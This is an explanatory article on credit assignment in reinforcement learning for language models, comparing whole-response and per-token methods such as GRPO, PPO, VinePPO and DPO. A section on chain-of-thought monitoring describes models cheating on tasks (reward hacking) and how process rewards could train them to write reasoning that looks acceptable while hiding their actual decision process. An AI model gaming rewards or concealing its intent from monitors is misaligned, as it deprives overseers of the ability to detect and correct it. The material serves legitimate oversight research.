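# Sequence-Level and Token-Level Credit Assignment in Language Model Training, and What They Mean for Overseeing Reasoning

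## How reasoning models are trained on rewards, and two ways to describe it

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of a process contributed to its result. This is awkward for language models because they write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but are usually trained on a single reward given after the last token. A sequence-level method treats the whole response as a single choice and credits all of it equally, while a token-level method treats each token as a separate choice and may credit each one differently. The difference matters most for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, because the people who oversee these models read that working for signs of what the model is trying to do.

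### The training loop

The training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward instead of by copying correct examples. In a typical round, the trainer draws a prompt from a dataset, such as a math problem with a known answer. The model samples several responses, each consisting of reasoning text (usually called "chain of thought") followed by an answer. A checker, often a short piece of code, compares each answer with the known one and returns a score of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

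In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls the loop reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It grew out of an older procedure for tasks that no program can check, such as writing a good summary. In that procedure, people compare responses, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then uses the reward model's score in place of a checker's.

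An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer or result. A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as a line of a proof. Outcome rewards are easy to produce and hard to dispute, but they provide very little information per token. Lambert mentions problems on which reasoning models write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and an outcome reward gives all of that text a single score.

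### One choice or many

Write x for the prompt and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) for a response of n tokens. The policy, π, is the model regarded as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. Since the model picks each token on the basis of what precedes it, that probability is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A reward function R(x, y) scores the finished response y to a prompt x, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average score over prompts and sampled responses.

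The sequence-level view treats training as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt x is the context, the whole response y is the action, and R(x, y) is the reward. Each episode has one action and one reward. In an example from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the context is a question about the best time of day to steal from a convenience store, and the action is the model's entire reply. The set of possible actions is very large. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training the early language model GPT-2 to continue a passage in a given style. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens and each continuation was 24 tokens long, so there were more than 10¹¹² possible actions for every prompt.

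The token-level decision process cuts the same response into steps. As Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set it out (with slightly different numbering):

- The state at step t is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The first state is x alone.
- The action at step t is the next token, yₜ.
- The next state is the old state with yₜ appended. Nothing random happens here.
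- The reward is 0 at every step except the one where the model produces its end-of-sequence token. There it is R(x, y).

This setup is a Markov decision process, but an unusual one. In a standard exercise that Lambert describes, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Physics determines where the pole goes next, and the program earns a point for every step the pole stays up. In text generation, by contrast, the only randomness comes from the model sampling from its vocabulary, and the feedback comes at the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same formulation and adds that a response also ends when it reaches a maximum length, and that the discount factor is 1, so a late reward counts as much as an early one.

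The token rewards along a response add up to R(x, y), so the two descriptions set the same objective, as Han and Hu note. This does not show whether they also lead to the same update.

For a single question and answer, the bandit description is exact at the level of whole responses. A reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit if the chosen action has no effect on the next state (Cai, 2025, *One Framework to Rule Them All*). That condition holds here because the trainer draws the next prompt from the dataset whatever the model wrote. It fails for an agent that runs code, reads the output and continues, if each message counts as one action, because what the agent writes then changes what it reads next. The token-level rule that nothing random happens between steps can also fail for such an agent, since part of the next state comes from outside the model.

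The token-level description does supply something that the bandit lacks, which is a place to put credit for part of a response. Let V(s) be the expected final reward if the model carries on writing from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected final reward if it first adds token a and then carries on. The advantage of the token is

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better that token makes the expected reward than the average token at the same point, where the average weights each token by its probability. A positive advantage means that the token helped, given everything already on the page. The catch is that nobody observes Q or V. The trainer has finished responses and their scores, and has to estimate the rest, sometimes with a critic, a learned model that predicts the expected reward from a partial response.

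In the bandit there is only one decision to credit, and its credit is the reward, usually minus a baseline. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, and a common choice is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Programmers often call this difference an "advantage" too, and they copy it to every token of the response, as Lambert shows in sample code. The copied number is a score for the whole response and does not measure any single token.

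### Where the two descriptions came from

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler who pulls one arm sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) applied this idea to translation. Translation systems of the time learned from reference translations, which are expensive. Sokolov and colleagues asked how much a system could learn if it received only a score for the one translation it produced, as it might from a user.

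In the experiments, the algorithm sampled a translation, received a score from a simulated user, and shifted its weights away from the features of poorly scored samples. The score was based on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that the algorithm never saw. The system had been built on text from outside the news domain, and its BLEU on news commentary rose from 0.258 to 0.271. A system with full access to in-domain references reached 0.285, so training on one score per sentence closed a little under half of the gap. The paper also distinguished its approach from earlier work that had modeled language tasks as a series of states with actions and rewards at each, so the contrast between the two descriptions is older than large language models.

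Two papers applied the approach to neural translation a year later: *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) and *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between that work and the later training of language models on human feedback.

The later work, however, used an optimizer built for games and robotics, where an episode actually consists of many steps. Ziegler and colleagues scored whole outputs with a reward model and then trained with this optimizer, proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explicitly treated each token as a time step, although its reward model scored only entire summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner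 of ChatGPT. It called its set-up "a bandit environment" and in the next few lines added a penalty at every token and a value function, also called a critic.

Why bring in tokens at all, if the reward covers the whole response? Two components of PPO training ask for them. A critic predicts the final reward from a partial response, so partial responses have to count as states. The other is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's token probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) For the token yₜ, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) writes the penalty's contribution to the reward as

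−β × [log π(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

with β setting its strength and π_ref standing for the reference model. The reward model's score still lands on the last token only. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement as the usual one. With such a penalty in the reward, the intermediate rewards are no longer zero, and the clean definition above needs an amendment. For reasoning models the amendment often drops out again: according to Lambert, many training runs now switch the penalty off.

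Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, called the hybrid of a bandit-style reward and per-token optimization an "interesting contradiction". Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that if only full responses earn a true reward, it makes more sense to model the response as one action and drop the machinery for partial ones. In their tests, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a sequence-level method whose baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. This is decent evidence for dialogue and summarization, the tasks they used, but weaker evidence for responses that run to tens of thousands of tokens, where a great deal can go right or wrong between the prompt and the score.

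Both conventions are in use today, sometimes in a single program. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilizing this kind of training, lists "token-level" and "response-level" formulations as the two that people commonly consider.

### Why overseers care where the reasoning text came from

Developers and auditors read reasoning text, or have another model read it, to catch misbehavior that the final answer would not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, government institutes and universities, argues for this practice. When a model cheats on a task, its reasoning text often makes this explicit, with phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

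In the Transformer architecture, which nearly all leading models use, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. A monitor can still use that reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues warn against reading too much into a clean-looking transcript when the model could have done the work without writing.

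How far to trust a model's reasoning text depends on how training shaped it. Under a pure outcome reward, training shapes the text only according to whether it leads to a right answer. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their effect on the result. A monitor may therefore find things in the text that training discourages in the visible output, such as an intention to cheat. However, nothing in the reward favors legible English, so the text may also become hard to read. Process rewards could make the reasoning safer or more valid, but they could also teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable and no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions. Even a reward on the answer alone might affect the style of the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

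"Trained on outcomes only" describes where the score comes from, but not which tokens the update makes more likely, which depends on how credit is assigned. A sequence-level method applies the same number to every token of the reasoning text, whether or not that token contributed to the answer.

Overseers want monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior from what the monitor can observe, such as the reasoning text. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates the two and scores only whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer required.

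Much recent work instead reuses a set of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025), which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains. In one kind, experimenters change the model's input, check that its behavior changes in response, and test whether a monitor can detect the influence. In another, they pose problems that can only be solved in a few known ways and look for one of those ways in the reasoning. In a third, the monitor must use the reasoning to predict known properties of the output. The version in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) doesn't let the monitor see the final answer.

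A common score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) by its specificity (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks this score over the course of training. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to publish such figures alongside their models, and some now do. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a set for the language model Beam.

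### A small example

A small example that can be worked by hand makes the rest of the argument easier to follow. Suppose that a model's first token is either A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the model works through the problem. After B, it writes filler that looks like reasoning but doesn't help solve the problem. The final answer is right with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. A right answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.

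In the contextual bandit description, the action is the whole response, from the first token to the answer, and the choice between A and B is just part of it. In the token-level description, the model starts in state x and moves to (x, A) or (x, B). It has received no reward yet in either state, but its expected reward is twice as high in (x, A). Because the checker scores only the answer, two in five of the responses that open with filler will receive the full reward, and one in five of those that open with real work will receive none.

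## When the two descriptions give the same update

The contextual bandit and the token-level decision process have the same objective, the average score of the model's responses. They also give the same update on average if a few conditions hold, but most practical training methods break at least one of these conditions.

### The gradient, derived twice

Training moves the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average score fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. For one prompt x, the average score J is the sum, over every possible response y, of π(y | x) × R(x, y). Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so ∇J is the sum of ∇π(y | x) × R(x, y). Nobody can add up that many terms, but ∇π = π × ∇log π, so the sum equals an average over responses that the model samples:

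∇J = E[ R(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x) ]

where E stands for that average. This is the bandit's gradient. The trainer samples a response, scores it, and makes it more likely in proportion to its score, which is the method called REINFORCE.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | s₁) + log π(y₂ | s₂) + … + log π(yₙ | sₙ)

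Putting this into the gradient gives one term per token:

∇J = E[ Σₜ R(x, y) × ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

Every token has the same multiplier, R. The token-level process would use the advantage instead, and it takes two steps to get there.

Once the text before position t, sₜ, and the token at that position, yₜ, are fixed, the model could still finish in many ways. Q(sₜ, yₜ) is defined as the average of the score R over those endings. Since ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the same for all of them, replacing R with Q does not change the average update.

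Next, subtract V(sₜ). The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a push that raises one must lower others, and ∇log π(a | sₜ) averages to zero over the tokens a that the model might pick. Multiplying it by a number that doesn't depend on the pick still gives an average of zero. The trainer can therefore subtract V(sₜ) for free:

∇J = E[ Σₜ advantage(sₜ, yₜ) × ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

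Han and Hu give both versions of the gradient. The same cancellation explains why a baseline can reduce noise without changing the expected update.

### What the identity needs

- The samples are fresh: they come from the very model that the trainer is updating. With samples from an older copy, correcting whole responses and correcting single tokens aim at different objectives, although *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the token version is a good approximation when the two models are close.
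- The final reward counts in full at every position, with no discount for tokens far from the end. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard setting for generating text.
- The update adds up the token terms and leaves the sum alone. Dividing it by the length of the response, as some methods do, gives long and short responses different weights.
- The baseline doesn't depend on the token it helps to judge. The average score of the other responses to the prompt qualifies. An average that includes the response itself does not, strictly speaking, but Han and Hu show that for a group of G responses it only shrinks the update by a factor of (G − 1)/G, which a larger learning rate undoes.
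- The token advantages are correct. A critic's guess at V is harmless as a baseline even when it is wrong, but a wrong guess at Q, used in place of the actual reward, shifts the expected update.

The two descriptions don't need predictable transitions to give the same update. The bandit description is no longer exact for tasks with several turns, as *SeeUPO* (2026) also points out, but the gradient identity still holds. A tool's output may be random, but its probability, given what the model wrote, doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. This leaves a sum over the tokens that the model wrote.

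### The small example, solved

In the example from the previous section, the model opens with A (real work) or B (filler) with equal probability, and then answers correctly with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. The average reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The advantage of A is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and the advantage of B is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Now take the bandit view, with 0.6 as the baseline. Every token of a response with a right answer gets a credit of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and every token of a response with a wrong answer gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. For responses that open with B, the average credit is

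0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.2

and for those that open with A it is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2. These are the token advantages again.

Single samples look quite different, and 30% of them move the first choice in the wrong direction. This happens when a right answer after B pushes B up or a wrong answer after A pushes A down.

Suppose one parameter z sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), starting from z = 0. With exact token advantages, every sample moves z by +0.1 (times the learning rate). With whole-response credit, a sample moves z by +0.3, +0.2, −0.2 or −0.3. The average move is still +0.1, but the standard deviation is about 0.22, so a trainer has to average 20 samples to reduce the noise to half the average move.

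That noise comes from the other tokens. In plain text generation, the credit of a whole response, measured against V(x), is exactly the sum of its tokens' advantages. When a response opens with B and ends well, B contributes −0.2 and the later tokens contribute +0.6, for a total of +0.4. When it ends badly, the later tokens contribute −0.4. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update in this way and treats the contributions of all the other tokens as noise around the token's own signal. For B, the noise averages 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, but in a response of thousands of tokens it can be far larger than the signal.

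Much of the criticism of whole-response credit concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the result to every token of that response. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives the example of two responses, one right and one wrong, that share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last. The shared tokens receive credit of opposite signs in the two responses. The paper correctly calls this a high-variance estimate of each token's contribution, not a deterministic error.

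*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the complaint more strongly. If a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces every token equally, including preamble and filler. This is true of a single response, but it doesn't mean that training favors filler on average. Suppose that after A the model writes either "so" or "thus", and the choice has no effect on the answer. Both words then receive the same average credit, +0.2. Raising one word's probability lowers the other's, so the two pushes cancel on average, and a token that makes no difference gets no net push. In a finite batch the cancellation is imperfect, so irrelevant wording can drift at random.

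### The best policy under a KL penalty

The two descriptions also agree on where training should end up if the objective includes a KL penalty. The per-token penalties along a response add up to β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], so both views maximize the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

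where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part is out of the policy's control, and the divergence is zero only when π is π*.

This formula gives a probability to each whole response, as in the bandit. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows how to split it exactly into token choices. Let F(s) be β log E[exp(R/β)], with the average taken over the ways the reference model might finish from state s. This is a "soft" value that gives extra weight to the good endings. Then

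π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((F(s, a) − F(s))/β)

where (s, a) is the state after adding token a. When these are multiplied along a response, each intermediate F appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the reward at the end and the F of the prompt are left, and exp(F(x)/β) is Z(x).

In the example, with the starting model as the reference and a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the optimal policy answers correctly more than 99.99% of the time but still opens with filler in a third of its responses. The reference model's correct responses opened with A twice as often as with B, and the optimal policy keeps that ratio because a correct answer earns the same reward either way. The gradient pushes against B at first, while opening with B makes a correct answer less likely, but this push fades as the model learns to recover from B.

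Zhang also warns against using ordinary advantages in the exponent. They give a different target because they assume the model will keep writing as it does now. In the example, the probability of A would be 0.98 instead of 0.67.

Random tool outputs cause a problem here, although they did not affect the gradient identity. Suppose the model has only one possible action, after which a tool succeeds or fails by chance. The whole-response formula would make success more likely, which no policy can do. According to Zhang, token-level equations that leave the tool's probabilities unchanged still work.

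If the trainer turns off the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, regardless of how its responses begin. The policy that training finds depends on the starting point and the details of the updates.

### Is the token-level description worth keeping?

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that treating each token as a separate action is unnecessary, at least for training on human preferences. Once a token is chosen, the next state is fixed, and there is no true reward before the end, so they reduced the process to two states, the prompt and the finished response.

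One comparison in their experiments comes close to isolating this choice. "Vanilla policy gradient" treats each token as an action and uses a learned baseline for each partial response, while their REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and uses a running average of past rewards as its baseline. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with existing responses. On summarization, it preferred REINFORCE's outputs 70.7% of the time and vanilla policy gradient's 70.4%. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4% with Pythia, and 55.3% and 52.3% with Llama. Both methods have the same expected gradient, so one should expect gaps about this small.

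PPO did much worse, with 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%. Treating each token as an action cannot explain the gap, since vanilla policy gradient does that too. A more likely cause is a PPO setting called λ. When λ is below 1, the critic's estimates replace part of the actual reward, and PPO's reward fell steadily as Ahmadian and colleagues lowered λ. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it helped slightly, if anything. In the Llama dialogue test, PPO's replies also averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, so that run may have had another problem too. These results don't show that all tokens deserve equal credit.

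*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the bandit argument to long mathematical reasoning. It trains a critic to predict the chance of success from the prompt alone and gives every token the credit R − V(x), while the PPO baseline uses R − V(sₜ). Averaged over five math benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 48.06 with SPPO and 44.06 with PPO, which was slightly below its score before training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.11 with SPPO and 56.44 with PPO.

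Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the bandit formulation because PPO still failed when they gave its critic their loss function. This rules out the loss function as the explanation, but explanations other than the formulation remain. V(x) and V(sₜ) are both legitimate baselines, so with fresh samples the expected update is the same. An accurate V(sₜ) should usually reduce noise, since it removes the effect of earlier tokens. If using V(sₜ) made training worse, the critic's value estimates for partial responses were probably inaccurate, since these are much harder to estimate than the difficulty of a prompt.

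Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make a more radical argument in *RL in Name Only?*. They call the usual token-level process "degenerate" because it assumes that the state is only the list of past actions and that the final reward is spread evenly over all tokens. Under these assumptions, they argue, GRPO amounts to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model generates responses, a checker sorts them, and the model trains on the result as if it were ordinary text. They start from the GRPO objective, drop the KL penalty, assume that clipping never applies, and separate the right responses from the wrong ones. The resulting objective raises the probability of right responses and lowers that of wrong ones.

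They then trained models with GRPO and with three filtered variants, drawing new samples from the current model throughout. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
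|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, right responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, wrong responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Larger models gave similar results on GSM8K. DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 82.4% with GRPO and 83.7% with the variant that used both kinds of response, and Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% and 91.5%.

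The variant that trains on both right and wrong responses gives right ones a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, which is the reward minus a baseline of 0.5. Training only on right responses corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong ones corresponds to a baseline of 1. All three are policy gradient methods. Leaving aside the division by length, their expected updates for a given prompt point in the same direction as GRPO's and differ only in size. The equivalence is real, but it holds because fine-tuning on fresh samples sorted by reward is already reinforcement learning, even when it is called supervised.

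The methods scored nearly the same on GSM8K, where a starting score of 0.07% suggests that much of the early gain came from learning to state answers in the expected form. On Countdown with the larger model, GRPO beat training on only right responses by almost 18 points, and training on only wrong responses failed completely. Methods with the same expected update direction can still differ greatly in how noisy their updates are.

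The word "degenerate" also conflates a property of text generation with a method of estimating credit. In text generation, the state is a list of past actions, but this doesn't make the steps equivalent. In a maze with fixed walls, the moves made so far also determine the position, and some moves are still better than others. GRPO estimates credit by spreading the reward evenly. Another estimator could spread it differently within the same process, and A would still have an advantage of +0.2 over the average opening.

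Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested a version of filtered fine-tuning that is further from GRPO. It sampled responses once, from the untrained model, and trained only on the correct ones. The task, given to Qwen3-4B-Base, was to count or sum the numbers left after a series of filtering steps. Chaudhry tuned the filtered method over 27 runs and did not tune GRPO, but GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on three sets of prompts. On the set with the largest gap, GRPO reached 77.8%, compared with 66.9% for filtered fine-tuning and 67.3% for the untrained model.

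This shows that the equivalence depends on the conditions. It doesn't contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose variants kept drawing new samples. When Chaudhry resampled from the current model, for three rounds in all, filtered fine-tuning recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The rest could be due to the wrong responses, which only GRPO used, or to GRPO drawing new samples 300 times, and the experiment can't separate the two.

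Chaudhry also ran GRPO once with a coin flip in place of the checker. The coin flip doesn't depend on what the model writes, so every token's true advantage is zero and the expected update is zero or close to it. But accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%.

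## Estimating each token's credit from a single final score

Giving every token in a response the same credit is the least compute-intensive way to estimate a token's advantage from a final score. Other methods train a second network, sample more text, or compare two models' probabilities.

### One number for the whole response

GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) both work this way. In a group of G responses to the same prompt, the credit for response i, with reward rᵢ, is

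- GRPO: (rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / (standard deviation of all G rewards)
- RLOO: rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards

If a tool wrote part of the text, the trainer leaves that part out of the update, as *CriticSearch* (2025) does with search results.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save the resources PPO uses for a critic, which is typically as large as the model it helps to train, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). But GRPO usually needs more responses per prompt, as Lambert points out, because the model learns only from how responses to the same prompt compare. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

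Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If four responses in a group of eight are right, GRPO gives each right response a credit of +1 and each wrong one −1, while RLOO gives +0.57 and −0.57. If only one is right, GRPO gives it +2.65 and the others −0.38, while RLOO gives +1 and −0.14. The total absolute credit is 34% smaller in the second case than in the first under GRPO, and 56% smaller under RLOO. GRPO therefore gives more weight than RLOO does to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert calls this a bias, but warns that removing it has a downside, because a single success on a hard prompt may be the most useful response in the batch.

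The convention for computing the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) mentions, also affects the size of the credits. In a group of two with one right answer, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size G gives credits of ±1, and dividing by G − 1 gives ±0.71.

Neither method can tell the tokens of one response apart, which is what a critic is for.

### Predicting the score with a critic

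PPO's critic is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, V̂(s), the predicted final reward from state s. The trainer adjusts it to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that actually arrive. A token's immediate effect is then the change in the prediction when the model adds it:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, which is zero until the last token, and the prediction after the last token is zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes with shrinking weights. Without discounting, it is

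credit(yₜ) = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V̂(sₜ).

In the running example, the chance of a right answer is 0.6 at the start and 0.4 after the filler opening B. If a response opens with B and still reaches the right answer, a perfect critic gives B a credit of −0.2 with λ = 0 and +0.4 with λ = 1, so a low λ removes a lot of noise when the critic is accurate. But if the critic wrongly keeps predicting 0.6 after B, the credit with λ = 0 is always 0. With λ = 1, it is +0.4 or −0.6, depending on the answer, and still averages −0.2.

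*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested critics on math problems and found that the critics' predictions were often far off and barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. This may explain why methods that drop the critic lose so little performance. It also fits the SPPO result in the previous section, where a critic that saw only the prompt worked better than one that judged partial responses.

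### Sampling fresh continuations

In most reinforcement learning problems it is hard to go back to an earlier state and try again. With text, the trainer can simply feed a partial response back to the model. VinePPO uses this to replace the critic. It samples K continuations from a state s, scores them, and takes the average:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

The credit for a step that leads from s to s′ is V̂(s′) − V̂(s). To save computation, VinePPO estimates values only at the boundaries between reasoning steps, so all tokens in a step share the same credit. It uses the continuations only to estimate values and trains on the original response. The expected update is correct for any K, even K = 1.

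With a small K, however, the estimate is noisy. For the filler opening B, whose true advantage is −0.2, whole-response credit has a standard deviation of 0.49. Nine continuations from each of the two states reduce this to 0.23, which is still larger than the advantage's magnitude, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 48 from each state. For a response with 20 steps, even nine continuations per boundary add roughly as much text as 90 full responses, since the average continuation is about half as long as a full response.

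Even so, the method worked well in experiments. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They kept PPO's settings and changed only how they estimated the advantage. Each iteration was generally slower, but VinePPO matched the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better. Because only one component changed, this is good evidence that better credit assignment helps.

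This is weaker evidence for the long responses of current reasoning models. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) gives typical response lengths of 200 to 800 tokens for GSM8K, 1,000 to 5,000 for MATH, and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for harder competition problems. Zhang also notes that no study has systematically tested whether a fixed computing budget is better used on many responses with crude credit or fewer with precise credit.

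One way to reduce computation is to sample only at the steps that affect the outcome. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, and in one response they show, a single step accounted for all of the change. Two later methods in Zhang's survey use this idea to choose where to sample. Segment Policy Optimization divides the reasoning where it moves from one subproblem to another. TEMPO branches the response into a tree at points where the model could have continued differently, and passes the branches' scores back up the tree.

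Feeding text back may not restore the model's exact internal state, which includes stored intermediate computations and the state of the random sampler. Zhang therefore recommends running the same branch several times to see how much the results vary without any intended change.

### Reading credit out of a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward:

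R(x, y) = β × log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

When two responses answer the same prompt, the Z term cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the preferences.

That derivation is a bandit argument about whole responses. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that it also works token by token. The log-ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens, and each term can serve as that token's credit:

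credit(yₜ) = β × log[π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

where π is the DPO-trained model. For an optimal policy, this is exactly the change in the "soft" value F from the previous section. It costs one pass through each of the two models and needs no extra samples.

It differs from the advantage that appears in the policy gradient, though. In the running example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy opens with real work (A) two thirds of the time, up from half. This gives A a credit of +0.03 and B a credit of −0.04, compared with true advantages of +0.2 and −0.2 under the current policy. The credits are small because the optimal policy nearly always recovers from a bad opening. The log-ratio also can't average above zero over what the reference model would write, so a slightly negative credit doesn't show that a token was a mistake. And the theory guarantees an advantage for some reward function that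 fits the preferences, but more than one token-level reward function fits them.

Early evidence that DPO learns useful token credit was limited. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The log-ratios changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. This was a qualitative demonstration, and they asked for larger studies. In a second test, they searched for responses with a high total probability, which in theory is equivalent to searching for a high reward. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse.

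Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, fed these credits back into training. Their method first trains a DPO model, π_dpo, and then runs PPO with this reward at every token:

β₁ × log[π_dpo(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] − β₂ × log[π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

The second term is the usual KL penalty. A small reward model adds a score at the last token, which helps keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

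They tested it with Llama-3-8B on two benchmarks in which a language model judges chat responses. The table gives win rates, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO: reward model's score at the end | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| DPO credits at every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| DPO credits summed at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
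| DPO credits summed at the end of the response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| DPO credits at every token, with the total set to the reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

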